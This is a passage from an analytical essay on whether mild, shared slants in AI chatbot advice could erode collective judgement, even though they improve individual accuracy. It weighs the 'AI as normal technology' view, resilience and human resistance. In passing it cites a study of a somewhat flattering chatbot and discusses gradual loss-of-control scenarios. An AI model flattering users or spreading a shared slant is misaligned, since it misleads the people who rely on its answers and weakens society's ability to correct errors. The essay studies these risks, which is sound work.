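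Their point about speed applies better to delegated work than to advice. Google showed AI answers to 2 billion people without any workplace having to reorganise. A shared slant in advice can therefore spread quickly even if AI replaces few employees, but it falls far short of the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities for the alternatives. Someone could accept their forecast and still worry about a 5% chance of something far worse. Kolt argues that regulators should give extra weight to worst cases when they compare costs and benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that it can absorb harm and recover. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a later defence of their essay *AI as Normal Technology*,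 contrasts this with drastic measures such as restricting who can have advanced AI, which would depend on a single point of control. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan sums up society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track".

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two authors say they should have made it clearer that resilience is important for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. For mild errors, resilience would mean more independent testing and easier correction, which are worth having whether or not a catastrophe is likely.

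### Better informed and still slanted

Sceptics can also cite evidence that AI answers make people's beliefs more accurate. In the British experiment on political issues, chatbot users learned as much as people who used internet search. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, a somewhat flattering chatbot still made decisions more accurate. If people would otherwise rely on a mixture of web pages, guesses and friends' opinions, heavy use of AI could reduce total error.

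That is compatible with a growing shared slant. Suppose that without AI, people's errors about the tax bill and the reform have a standard deviation of 0.5 and no common direction. Switching to the chatbot in the earlier example reduces the standard deviation to 0.3 but adds the slant of 0.02. Private losses fall from $25 to $9.04 per person, while the collective judgement gets slightly worse. An experiment that measured only individual accuracy would show a clear improvement. Real newspapers and websites have slants too, so the chatbot might also improve the collective judgement, but researchers would have to measure the direction of people's errors to find out.

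### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out society's response. In his view, the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the damage worse but none that slows it down. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that different countries make different choices. He borrows an image from the history of weapons, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

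He is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Christiano expects popular movements for reform. But all three assume that the resistance will fail, and they offer little evidence for that.

Jedlička also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could produce serious social conflict before any such system exists, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. He acknowledges that his historical examples illustrate patterns and cannot predict what will happen with AI.

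The main difficulty with mild errors is that people resist only what they can see, and few users notice a mild slant, whereas everyone would notice mass unemployment. Harms that could bring down a society on their own are therefore the least likely to escape complaint and would meet the most opposition. Christiano's scenario tries to address this problem by supposing that people see the changes but cannot agree on whether they are bad, because they are also getting richer.

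Researchers could begin to test that by measuring whether correction is getting weaker. They could track how long errors remain after someone reports them, how many later documents copy a false citation, and how often the same users check answers from one year to the next. Full Fact's before-and-after trial was a small start on the first measure.
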